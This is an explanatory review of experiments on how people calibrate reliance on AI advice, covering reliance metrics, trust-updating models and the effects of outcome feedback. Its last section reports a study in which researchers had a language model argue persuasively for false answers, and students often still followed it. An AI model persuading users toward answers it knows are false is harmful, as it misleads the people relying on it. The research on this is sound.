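# Outcome and reliance feedback for calibrating trust in AI advice

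## Calibrated reliance and the kinds of feedback

Calibrated reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment, and keeping to one's own judgment otherwise. This choice arises whenever an AI recommends and a person decides, as when a dermatologist examines a skin lesion that a model has rated malignant, or a judge reads a computed risk of rearrest before setting bail. Many researchers call much the same goal "appropriate reliance". *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses the word "calibrated" and ties good decisions to the user's ability to tell when to rely on the AI and when to override it.

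Feedback is one proposed way to build that ability. After deciding, the user learns how the case turned out, or how well they used the advice. In principle, someone who sees enough results can work out how often the AI is right, how often they are right themselves, and where the two differ. Testing whether people do this requires an experiment that records what they thought before they saw the advice.

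### The standard experiment

Psychologists call the usual design the judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge and the AI as the advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and predicted again. Because each participant answers twice, the researcher can see what the advice changed.

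To study feedback, researchers add a stage at the end of each problem. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. Participants were either laypeople answering school science questions or doctors choosing a diagnosis. After each final decision, the screen showed the correct answer and whether the user and the AI had each been right. The participant then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before the next problem.

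Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, criticize the two-answer design and prefer to show the advice from the start. They argue that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgment before the AI gives its advice, and that a first answer may anchor the second. But without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI followed it or already thought the same. Most researchers collect a first answer to avoid that ambiguity. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected a judgment before the advice.

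### Four results of a disagreement

When the user's first judgment matches the recommendation, the final decision reveals nothing about reliance, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out. The informative cases are the disagreements. Following a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, they distinguish four results, depending on who was right and what the user did:

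| | User follows the AI | User keeps their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user's first judgment wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI wrong, user's first judgment right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Overreliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Both labels depend on how the case turned out, so they can count a sensible decision as a mistake. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being right and the user only 60%. Following the AI is the calibrated choice, yet one time in ten it will be labeled overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definitions partly for this reason. A yes-or-no label also treats a near toss-up between person and AI the same as a case where one of them was clearly more likely to be right.

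Many tasks ask for a number, such as a price or a demand forecast, and there a user can move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the change in a user's estimate divided by the gap between the AI's estimate and the user's first one. Someone who first values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $240,000 has a weight of advice of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the user didn't move, and 1 means the user fully adopted the advice. The weight falls below 0 when a user moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when a user overshoots it. It also becomes unstable when the AI's estimate is close to the user's first one. If the AI had estimated $201,000 and the user had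 settled on $205,000, the weight would be 5. The formula doesn't include the true price, so a high weight can accompany a more accurate or a less accurate final estimate.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user working alone is right on 70. They give the same answer on 70 cases, of which 60 are right and 10 wrong. They disagree on the other 30, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time, the AI on 20 cases and the user on 10. If the user never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the final score depends entirely on how the user settles those 30 disagreements.

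Three users handle the disagreements differently. Ada follows the AI on half of them (15 cases) but cannot tell when it is wrong. Ben cannot tell either, but he follows it on 80%. Cleo follows the AI as often as Ada does, but she has some sense of when it is wrong.

| | Right advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Total followed (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
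| Ada | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Ben | 16 | 8 | 24 | 78 |
| Always following the AI | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Cleo | 14 | 1 | 15 | 83 |

Ben gets three more cases right than Ada, but he is no better at telling good advice from bad. He overrelies more than she does (8 cases against 5) and underrelies much less (4 against 10), which raises his accuracy overall because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. A study that measured only accuracy would rate Ben as the better user of AI advice, and a training programme that led people like Ada to rely on AI as Ben does would look like a success.

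Schoeffer and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their article, prove the general rule. If a user cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

where p is the AI's accuracy and A the share of recommendations the user follows. Whenever p is above one half, the line rises with A. In the 30 disagreements p is two-thirds, so following half of them yields 15 correct decisions and following 80% yields 18, which are Ada's and Ben's results. If the AI were the weaker party and lost most disagreements, the line would slope downwards and Ben would do worse than Ada. Blind following also has a ceiling. At best it brings the user up to the AI's own accuracy, 80 in the example, and Cleo passes that mark only because she chooses which advice to take.

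How often someone follows the AI therefore doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and the user follows 66.7% of its recommendations. The user's final accuracy can then fall anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

### Discrimination and the tendency to follow

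Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, provides separate measures for what Ben has more of and what Cleo has more of. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the user follows, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two rates after each has been converted to a position on the normal curve (its z-score):

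d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The overall tendency to follow advice, c, is minus the average of the same two z-scores. It is negative for users who lean towards accepting advice and positive for those who lean towards rejecting it. Ada follows right and wrong advice equally often, as does Ben, so both have a d′ of 0, but Ada's c is 0 and Ben's is −0.84. Cleo follows 70% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.4.

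Real users differ from both Ben and Cleo. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions and laypeople trying to spot deepfake videos. On average, the AI disagreed with the person in 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. People adopted the right advice only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, which means roughly 14 cases of underreliance and 3 of overreliance. By the formulas above, those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicates weak discrimination and a clear preference for one's own answer. If people had followed the AI at every disagreement, they would have got 21 of the 34 cases right instead of 17 or 18.

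Whether people need to change how much advice they take or get better at telling good advice from bad depends on the task. Berger and colleagues set a target equal to the accuracy of a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the advice, settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, about chance, so participants could have reached the target just by taking more advice. On book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and participants could have reached the target only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad. Feedback that persuades users to follow the AI more would therefore help with the hotel reviews but do little for the book reviews.

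Guo and colleagues make a similar separation in a different way. They compare actual users with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI equally often but picks the best cases on which to do so. The gap in performance between the two is the loss from poor discrimination. Any loss the ideal decision-maker still has from following the AI too often or too rarely is counted separately. They applied this method to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants had followed the AI more often than was best, but that this excess caused only a small loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong cases.

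An intervention can easily change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images, first unaided and then with advice from a mock-up AI. They told some of them to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warning reduced the benefit people got from correct advice. It may also have slightly reduced the harm from wrong advice, but that difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Being equally sceptical of good and bad recommendations is the reverse of Ben's mistake.

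### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude (the belief that the AI will help), while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clerk short of time may follow a system she distrusts, and a confident expert may override one he trusts.

Trust and reliance do move together, however. Among the doctors whom Srinivasan and Thomason studied, those reporting high trust before a case accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. We would expect this pattern if trust mainly affects how often doctors follow the AI, whether or not it is right. A fall in trust after a visible error can then look like learning when it only increases underreliance. This concern motivates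 research on algorithm aversion (using an algorithm less than its record warrants). Telling learning from underreliance requires data on how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, which a trust questionnaire doesn't provide.

### How researchers measure reliance now

The review by Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to do that sorting. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported plain accuracy, 13 a measure of overreliance and only 8 a measure of underreliance. Ten used a newer measure called relative AI reliance, and nine of those also used relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for calculating both from the four results. Relative AI reliance is the share of disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer, out of those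 where the user was right. Cleo scores 0.7 on the first and 0.9 on the second, while a perfect user scores 1 on both.

Researchers calculate even "overreliance" in different ways. Srinivasan and Thomason divide the disagreements in which the user followed wrong advice by all disagreements in which the AI was wrong, so Ada's rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The review's formula divides by all disagreements, so her rate is 5 out of 30, or 17%. An older convention, used in about half of the reviewed experiments, also counts cases where the user and the AI made the same mistake from the start. Ada has 10 of these, so her rate becomes 15 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, or 75%. All three rates describe the same behavior, so comparing overreliance rates across experiments is hazardous without checking the denominators.

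The review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most treated each decision as a one-off and did not track how reliance develops with experience. Few experiments in the wider field show participants the outcomes.

### Kinds of feedback

Users can learn different things from different kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback shows the correct answer or the actual result after the decision. Reliance feedback shows users how they used the advice, in one case or across many. Summary feedback gives totals after a block of cases. Psychologists who study judgment also use the term "cognitive feedback" for information about how a person's judgments relate to the evidence they see.

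| Kind | What the user might see | About the AI | About oneself | About the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "The lesion was benign" | Whether it was right this time | Whether one's first judgment was right | What a benign lesion looks like |
| Reliance feedback, one case | "You rejected a correct recommendation" | Whether it was right this time | Which way one erred in using the advice | Little, unless the case stays in view |
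| Summary feedback | "AI: 80 of 100 correct. You alone: 70" | Its overall accuracy | One's own overall accuracy | Nothing about particular cases |
| Cognitive feedback | "You give size more weight than the results justify" | Nothing, unless it covers the AI's judgments too | Which evidence one overuses or neglects | Which evidence predicts the result |

Outcome feedback contains the most information, but the user has to extract it. To learn from "the lesion was benign", a doctor must recall her first impression and the AI's advice, compare both with the answer, and keep a tally across patients. Timing also matters. In a rearrest-prediction experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, one of the ten in the pooled data, participants saw the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and the algorithm's predictions only for the later ones. They could therefore use the outcomes to learn about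 rearrest and their own guesses, but not about the algorithm.

A reliance label makes the comparison for the user, but it also judges the user's decision by its result. Someone who sensibly followed a recommendation with a 90% chance of being right, and was then told "you followed a wrong recommendation", would naturally but mistakenly conclude that they should follow the AI less next time. Totals over many cases reduce this problem, because good decisions turn out well more often than badly. Reliance feedback can also be given as totals. For example, Ada might read that she rejected 10 of the AI's 20 correct recommendations in cases where she and the AI disagreed.

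Totals have a different limit. If Ada sees "AI 80, you 70", she can correctly conclude that she should defer to the AI more often, as Ben does. But she cannot learn to act like Cleo, because a single total does not show which recommendations were bad. To do so, she needs individual cases with their answers, totals broken down by type of case, or some account of which evidence goes with the AI's mistakes.

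A stated accuracy figure, such as "this system is 80% accurate", is a description, though it resembles summary feedback. It gives the AI's accuracy on someone else's test cases, and the user has it before making any decisions. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as a source of prior belief, the expectation a user brings to the first case. It can help set that expectation, but it doesn't measure the user's own accuracy, and it doesn't change when the AI does. Peters and Scharlau told their participants at the outset that a validation test had found the AI very good at the task. Its advice was then right about 90% of the time for three blocks of images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and recovered to 90%, while the description stayed the same. A confidence score attached to each recommendation is also a description, and it may be wrong. One of the assistants that Srinivasan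 and Thomason built displayed more confidence than its accuracy justified, and users could check its scores against the correct answers that followed each decision.

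## How people update their trust after each outcome

A user who learns how a case turned out can compare the result with what they expected of the AI. If they expected it to be right and it was, they have little reason to change their mind. If it was wrong, their expectation should fall, and the surer they were, the further it should fall. Psychologists call the gap between the outcome and the expectation the prediction error. In the simplest learning rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to describe conditioning, the learner closes a fixed fraction of that gap each time:

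new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. A right answer raises the expectation to 82%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 72%. The wrong answer has four times the effect because it was more surprising, even though the learning rate is the same.

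### Learning what the AI's confidence means

This rule produces one number for the AI as a whole. Many systems also display a confidence score with each answer, and users then have to learn how far to believe the scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model this with a straight line on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. Perceived accuracy is how likely the user thinks it is that a given answer is right:

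log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence, and w is confidence sensitivity. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the scores at face value, a user with w = 0 ignores them, and a user with a negative w trusts the advice less when confidence is higher.

After each outcome, both numbers change in proportion to the prediction error, which is the outcome minus the perceived accuracy:

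new b = b + learning rate × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

The model has separate learning rates for b and w, and for right and wrong AI answers, which makes four rates per person.

Li and Steyvers estimated that their participants started with average values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose a person with these values sees an answer with a stated confidence of 80%. The log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of about 83%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.2 for both parameters, b falls by 0.17 to 0.43, and w falls by 0.23 to 0.46. The next time the AI displays 80% confidence, perceived accuracy is about 75%.

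| Stated confidence | Perceived accuracy before the error | Perceived accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 45% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% |
| 80% | 83% | 75% |

After the AI's error, perceived accuracy rises slightly for answers with 20% confidence. The user has learned that the AI is less reliable in general and that its confidence scores are less informative than they had assumed. At low confidence, the second lesson raises perceived accuracy more than the first lowers it. If the AI had been right, perceived accuracy at 80% confidence would have risen only from 83% to 84%.

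### The confidence experiment

To test whether people learn like this, Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. On each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots. They then saw which color the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence, judged whether it was right, and got immediate feedback. The two colors always had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out what the confidence scores meant. A perfect learner would have scored 97%.

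Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI:

| Version | Where right answers mostly fell | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% confidence | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% confidence | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% confidence | 42% | 69% |

Participants got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the standard AI, they went from accepting 72% of right answers to 90%, and from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 18%. Those averages correspond to a rise in d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, from about 0.6 to 2.2.

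The estimates of b and w show how participants adapted to the overconfident AI. With the average starting values, perceived accuracy passes 50% at a stated confidence of only about 30%, which helps explain why participants at first accepted 62% of this AI's wrong answers. By the last trial, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to almost 3, so perceived accuracy passed 50% at a stated confidence of about 66%, not far from the ideal cut-off of 75%.

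Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other three groups. Li and Steyvers call these participants non-learners, but they had learned to stop treating high confidence as a good sign. Their average w had fallen to about zero, while that of successful learners had reached −2.15, which means they treated high confidence as a bad sign. In the model, the difference comes from the learning rate for w, which after AI errors was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. These rates show where the two groups diverged but don't explain why, because Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same choices they used to sort the groups.

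The experiment leaves out much of what makes advice hard to use. Participants made no judgment of their own, so they never had to learn whether the AI was better than they were, and calibrated reliance depends on knowing that. The AI was also wrong half the time, which gave them about 25 errors to learn from. A system that errs once in 20 cases would have given them two or three. Participants also received immediate and complete feedback, whereas people who see no outcomes have to judge an AI by other signs, such as how often it agrees with them.

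### Counting successes and failures

A learner with a fixed learning rate reacts to the hundredth error as strongly as to the first, if the expectation is the same. In Bayesian models of trust, the later error has less effect because these models treat the user as counting the AI's successes and failures, with trust equal to the share of successes. The counts include some imaginary outcomes that represent the user's initial expectations. The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible accuracy is.

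Suppose a new user starts out trusting the AI as if they had seen it succeed 8 times and fail twice. One error changes the count to 8 out of 11, and trust falls from 80% to 73%. If the user instead saw 90 more cases at the same success rate, the count would be 80 out of 100, and an error would lower trust only to 79%. Counting is the same error-driven rule with a learning rate that shrinks as experience grows, from 1/11 for the new user to 1/101 for the experienced one. A shrinking rate helps if the AI's accuracy is stable, because one result shouldn't outweigh a long record, but it makes the user slow to notice when the AI changes.

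In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) tested a version of the counting model that lets a failure add more to the count than a success. They used data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats, and who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.072 on average. Two earlier models, whose updates don't shrink with experience, were off by 0.101 and 0.139. Guo and Yang credit the shrinking updates for much of this advantage. They also helped the model's predictions by giving it each person's first ten trust ratings and then a new one every ten trials.

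The counting model also fitted some people much better than others. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout, however well the drones performed, and some others' trust swung widely. Guo and Yang call these groups "disbelievers" and "oscillators", and the remainder "Bayesian decision makers". *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also fits a beta model to each person and finds three types.

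### How much beliefs move

A Bayesian model also provides a standard for how far beliefs should move. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

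Before each task, participants also said how accurate they would think the AI was after one right or one wrong answer. These replies show how much prior experience with the AI a person's belief implies. Someone who puts the AI at 60%, and would move to 64% after a success or 55% after a failure, is reasoning as if they had already seen about ten cases. In most task blocks, the researchers used these replies to set the standard for how far beliefs should move. Where the replies were unusable, they usually assumed ten cases. Participants' actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the standard required. Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was more accurate.

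"Half as far" is an average that describes few individual updates. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change after feedback. Among those that did, the slope against the Bayesian standard was 0.95, almost the full amount. Excluding the unchanged estimates is bound to raise the slope, so this doesn't show that people are nearly perfect Bayesians part of the time. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

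Participants were more likely to change their estimates when an outcome was further from what they expected, as an error-driven account predicts. Some never changed their estimates, although the outcomes they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. Both groups started with an error of about 30 percentage points. By the end of a task, the error had fallen to 21 points among the others but was still 30 among those who never changed their estimates, so showing people outcomes evidently doesn't guarantee that they use them.

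Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models on 656 ten-trial sequences of estimates. A model with no updating fitted best in 36% of the sequences. Among the models with updating, one that gives successes and failures different weights fitted best most often. But ten trials are too few to identify a person's rule with much certainty. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known model, the comparison identified the no-updating model correctly only 60% of the time and the model with different weights only 40% of the time.

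### Averages and expectations

A user might also judge the AI by a simple average of its recent results. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several such averages to estimate a user's trust without asking. One is the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. An error after a run of successes lowers this average by 20 percentage points at once and stops affecting it five cases later. Another is a smoothed average, which blends the newest result with the previous trust level in fixed proportions. This is the fixed-rate error-driven rule in different notation. They also tried subtracting the accuracy of the user's first answers from the AI's accuracy. This difference is closer to what calibrated reliance requires than the AI's accuracy alone.

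*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) uses "averaging" in another sense, to mean blending one's own estimate with the machine's. Its 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate, had a chance to revise their own and then saw the answer. Most blended the two estimates in a fairly steady proportion, however far apart they were. The blending model was the best fit for 36 participants at both the start and the end of the experiment, and for 77 in at least one of those phases. It describes how people use the trust they currently have, so it is compatible with the learning models, and some updating rule is still needed to explain why the proportion changes.

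Participants gave the machine's advice less weight when it became less accurate. At first, its estimates fell within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and the average weight of advice was 0.57. The researchers then made the estimates less accurate, with errors of up to 10 points, and the average weight fell to 0.32. On the first of these trials, before participants had seen any evidence of the change, the weight was still 0.50, down from 0.59 on the trial before. Most of the fall therefore came after they had seen outcomes.

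The learning models all start from an expectation, so the same outcome can affect users differently. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports that when people tried to spot deepfakes, their trust in an AI changed relative to the ability they expected of it, and their willingness to agree with it depended on that trust. The learning rate may also depend on surprise. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) models people who saw a "like" or "dislike" cue, heard a piece of music and rated it. In that model, the learning rate varies with the size of the prediction error, so learning can speed up after a run of surprises and slow down after a run of expected results.

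### Gains after successes and losses after failures

Almost every experiment that measures trust case by case finds that an AI error lowers trust more than a correct answer raises it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people try to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. Participants chose between two pictures, saw an automated recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The recommendations were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

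| User's first answer | Recommendation | User's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

With the user's own answers held constant, a wrong recommendation moved trust about three times as far as a right one. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that people give failures extra weight. But a user with a single learning rate who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time would produce the same ratio, because the prediction error is 0.75 after a failure and 0.25 after a success. That expectation would have been reasonable, since the aids in this experiment were right 80% of the time on average. We should therefore expect an unbiased learner using a good AI to react more strongly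 to failures than to successes.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a vial matched the prescription. The pharmacists completed two blocks of 100 trials with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. After each trial, they learned whether they and the AI had been correct. Their trust changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct prediction and 15.80 after a wrong one, a ratio of 5.3. The ratio would be 3.8 for someone who expected 79% accuracy and always closed the same fraction of the gap between that expectation and the outcome, counting a success as 100% and an error as 0%. If we read the trust ratings as estimates of accuracy, the pharmacists closed about 14% of the gap after a success and 20% after an error. On that reading, errors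 carried some extra weight, but much less than the raw numbers suggest. The comparison is rough, because "completely trust" doesn't mean "right 100% of the time".

The pharmacists' reactions also shrank with experience, as a counting model predicts. Each error lowered trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so after 20 more errors the drop was about 8 points smaller. Kim and colleagues analyzed trust ratings, not later decisions, so the results don't show whether the pharmacists overruled the AI more often after an error. A single vivid error can cause a much steeper drop in trust, which researchers study as algorithm aversion.

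Other evidence suggests that people give failures slightly more weight than successes, though not in every setting. When Biswas and colleagues compared outcomes that were equally far from what participants expected, participants were somewhat more likely to change their estimates after an AI failure than after a success. This may be partly because an estimate already near 100 has little room to rise. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, baseline trust had a higher learning rate after errors when the AI was overconfident (0.46, against 0.29 after correct answers), but a higher rate after correct answers when it was underconfident (0.51, against 0.14 after errors). Participants seem to have learned most from the outcomes that revealed the AI's particular fault, which a fixed tendency to give failures more weight wouldn't explain.

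### The user's own part in the outcome

Yang and colleagues also found that people judge the AI's answer partly by comparing it with their own. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the user's first answer had been wrong (1.9) than when it had been right (1.2). This makes sense if trusting the AI partly means believing it is better than you are, because in the first case the AI succeeded where the user failed.

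In two of the cases, the user started with the right answer and the aid was wrong. Users who kept their answer lowered their trust by 3.7 points, and those who switched lowered it by 5.0. This difference is harder to justify, because the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases and only the consequences for the user differed. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people judge a recommendation more harshly when things end badly. A different explanation is that people tend to switch when they trust the aid more, so the error surprises them more.

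Users appear to lose less trust in an AI after a mistake if they made the same mistake themselves. When the pharmacists correctly accepted a vial and the AI then wrongly objected, their trust fell by about 18 points. When they wrongly rejected a good vial and the AI did too, their trust fell by about 11 points, although this happened only 22 times.

### Where trust settles

If failures do carry extra weight, more feedback won't correct the result. In Guo and Yang's model, trust after very many cases settles at

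r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the AI's accuracy, s the weight of a success and f the weight of a failure. With equal weights, this is simply r, so trust ends up matching accuracy. Suppose instead that a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. Trust in an AI that is right 80% of the time then settles at about 62%. A user who is right 70% of the time, and who knows it, would go on preferring their own judgment to that of a better advisor, however many outcomes they saw.

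Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues did underestimate the aids' accuracy, if we again read their trust ratings as estimates of it. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Trust rose with accuracy but was 6 to 13 points too low.

Love and colleagues found a similar shortfall in how much people used advice. When the machine returned to its original accuracy, the weight of advice rose only from 0.32 to 0.46, short of the initial 0.57. Participants had become slightly better at the task by then, which would justify relying on the machine a little less. But their final estimates were off by 1.79 percentage points, compared with 1.58 at the start, so they had reduced their reliance too far.

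Love and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on an emotional reaction to machines. A single bad estimate is enough to refute the belief that a machine is always close to the truth, but a single good one can't refute the belief that it is erratic, because an erratic machine is sometimes close by luck. In their experiment, the erratic machine would have landed within 1.5 points of the truth 15% of the time. A Bayesian who was 99% sure that the machine was still erratic would need three good estimates in a row to become 75% sure that it had recovered.

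## What outcome feedback after every case does to reliance

In most of the experiments described so far, every participant saw outcomes. These experiments show how trust changes from case to case, but not how people would have used the advice without feedback. To find that out, researchers have to show outcomes to some participants and withhold them from others.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made this comparison for conversations with a language model. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plans before analyzing the data.

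### Five conversations with a language model

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that participants got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. Each conversation could last up to five minutes, but the average was little more than one. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

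The first four conversations gave the model a track record. For some participants it argued for the right answer all four times, for others twice, and for others never. In the fifth and final conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and Jones and colleagues measured how many participants switched to the model's answer.

They also had the model agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two, whatever its record. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement as a clue to the model's accuracy.

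In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations without seeing any answers.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer in the fifth, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

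A model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times when people got no feedback, but the model that had been wrong was much less persuasive when they did. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an AI advised people on whether someone was over or under 21, also found no overall learning without feedback.

The 61% is still high for a model that participants had just seen fail all four times. They were least confident on the final question, averaging 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Most students who saw feedback followed the always-wrong model even though they rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one.

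Participants also could not tell from the outcomes why the model was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. This matters for future reliance because a user can expect an honest but ignorant advisor to do better on easier questions, while a deceptive one may not.

Records as extreme as "always right" and "always wrong" also make learning easy. The difference between the always-right model and the half-right one is closer to what users face in practice, but the evidence from these two experiments is weaker for that comparison. The gap in persuasion between those two models was 15 percentage points with feedback and 2 points without it, but Jones and colleagues could not rule out that feedback had no effect on the gap.

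### Noticing errors without learning from them

Even without feedback, participants evidently found some of the model's false arguments unconvincing. The researchers had chosen the first four questions from those that participants felt most sure about. When the model disagreed with participants on these questions, a model that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time.

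This difference was already present in the first conversation, before the model had a track record. It didn't grow significantly over the next three conversations, and it disappeared in the final one. Participants had resisted particular false claims without becoming more wary of the model that made them. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but this hadn't affected whether they followed the model's advice.

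Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. If someone disagrees with an advisor and never learns who was right, the disagreement gives them little reason to doubt either the advisor or themselves. When participants saw the correct answer on the screen, persuasion changed with each conversation. Where the model disagreed with the participant, persuasion rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth for the always-right model, and fell from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one.

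### When a good record makes the next error more persuasive

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students may have differed in more than feedback. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They dropped the half-right record and added a second form of advice, a one-line hint from the AI that gave an answer without an argument.

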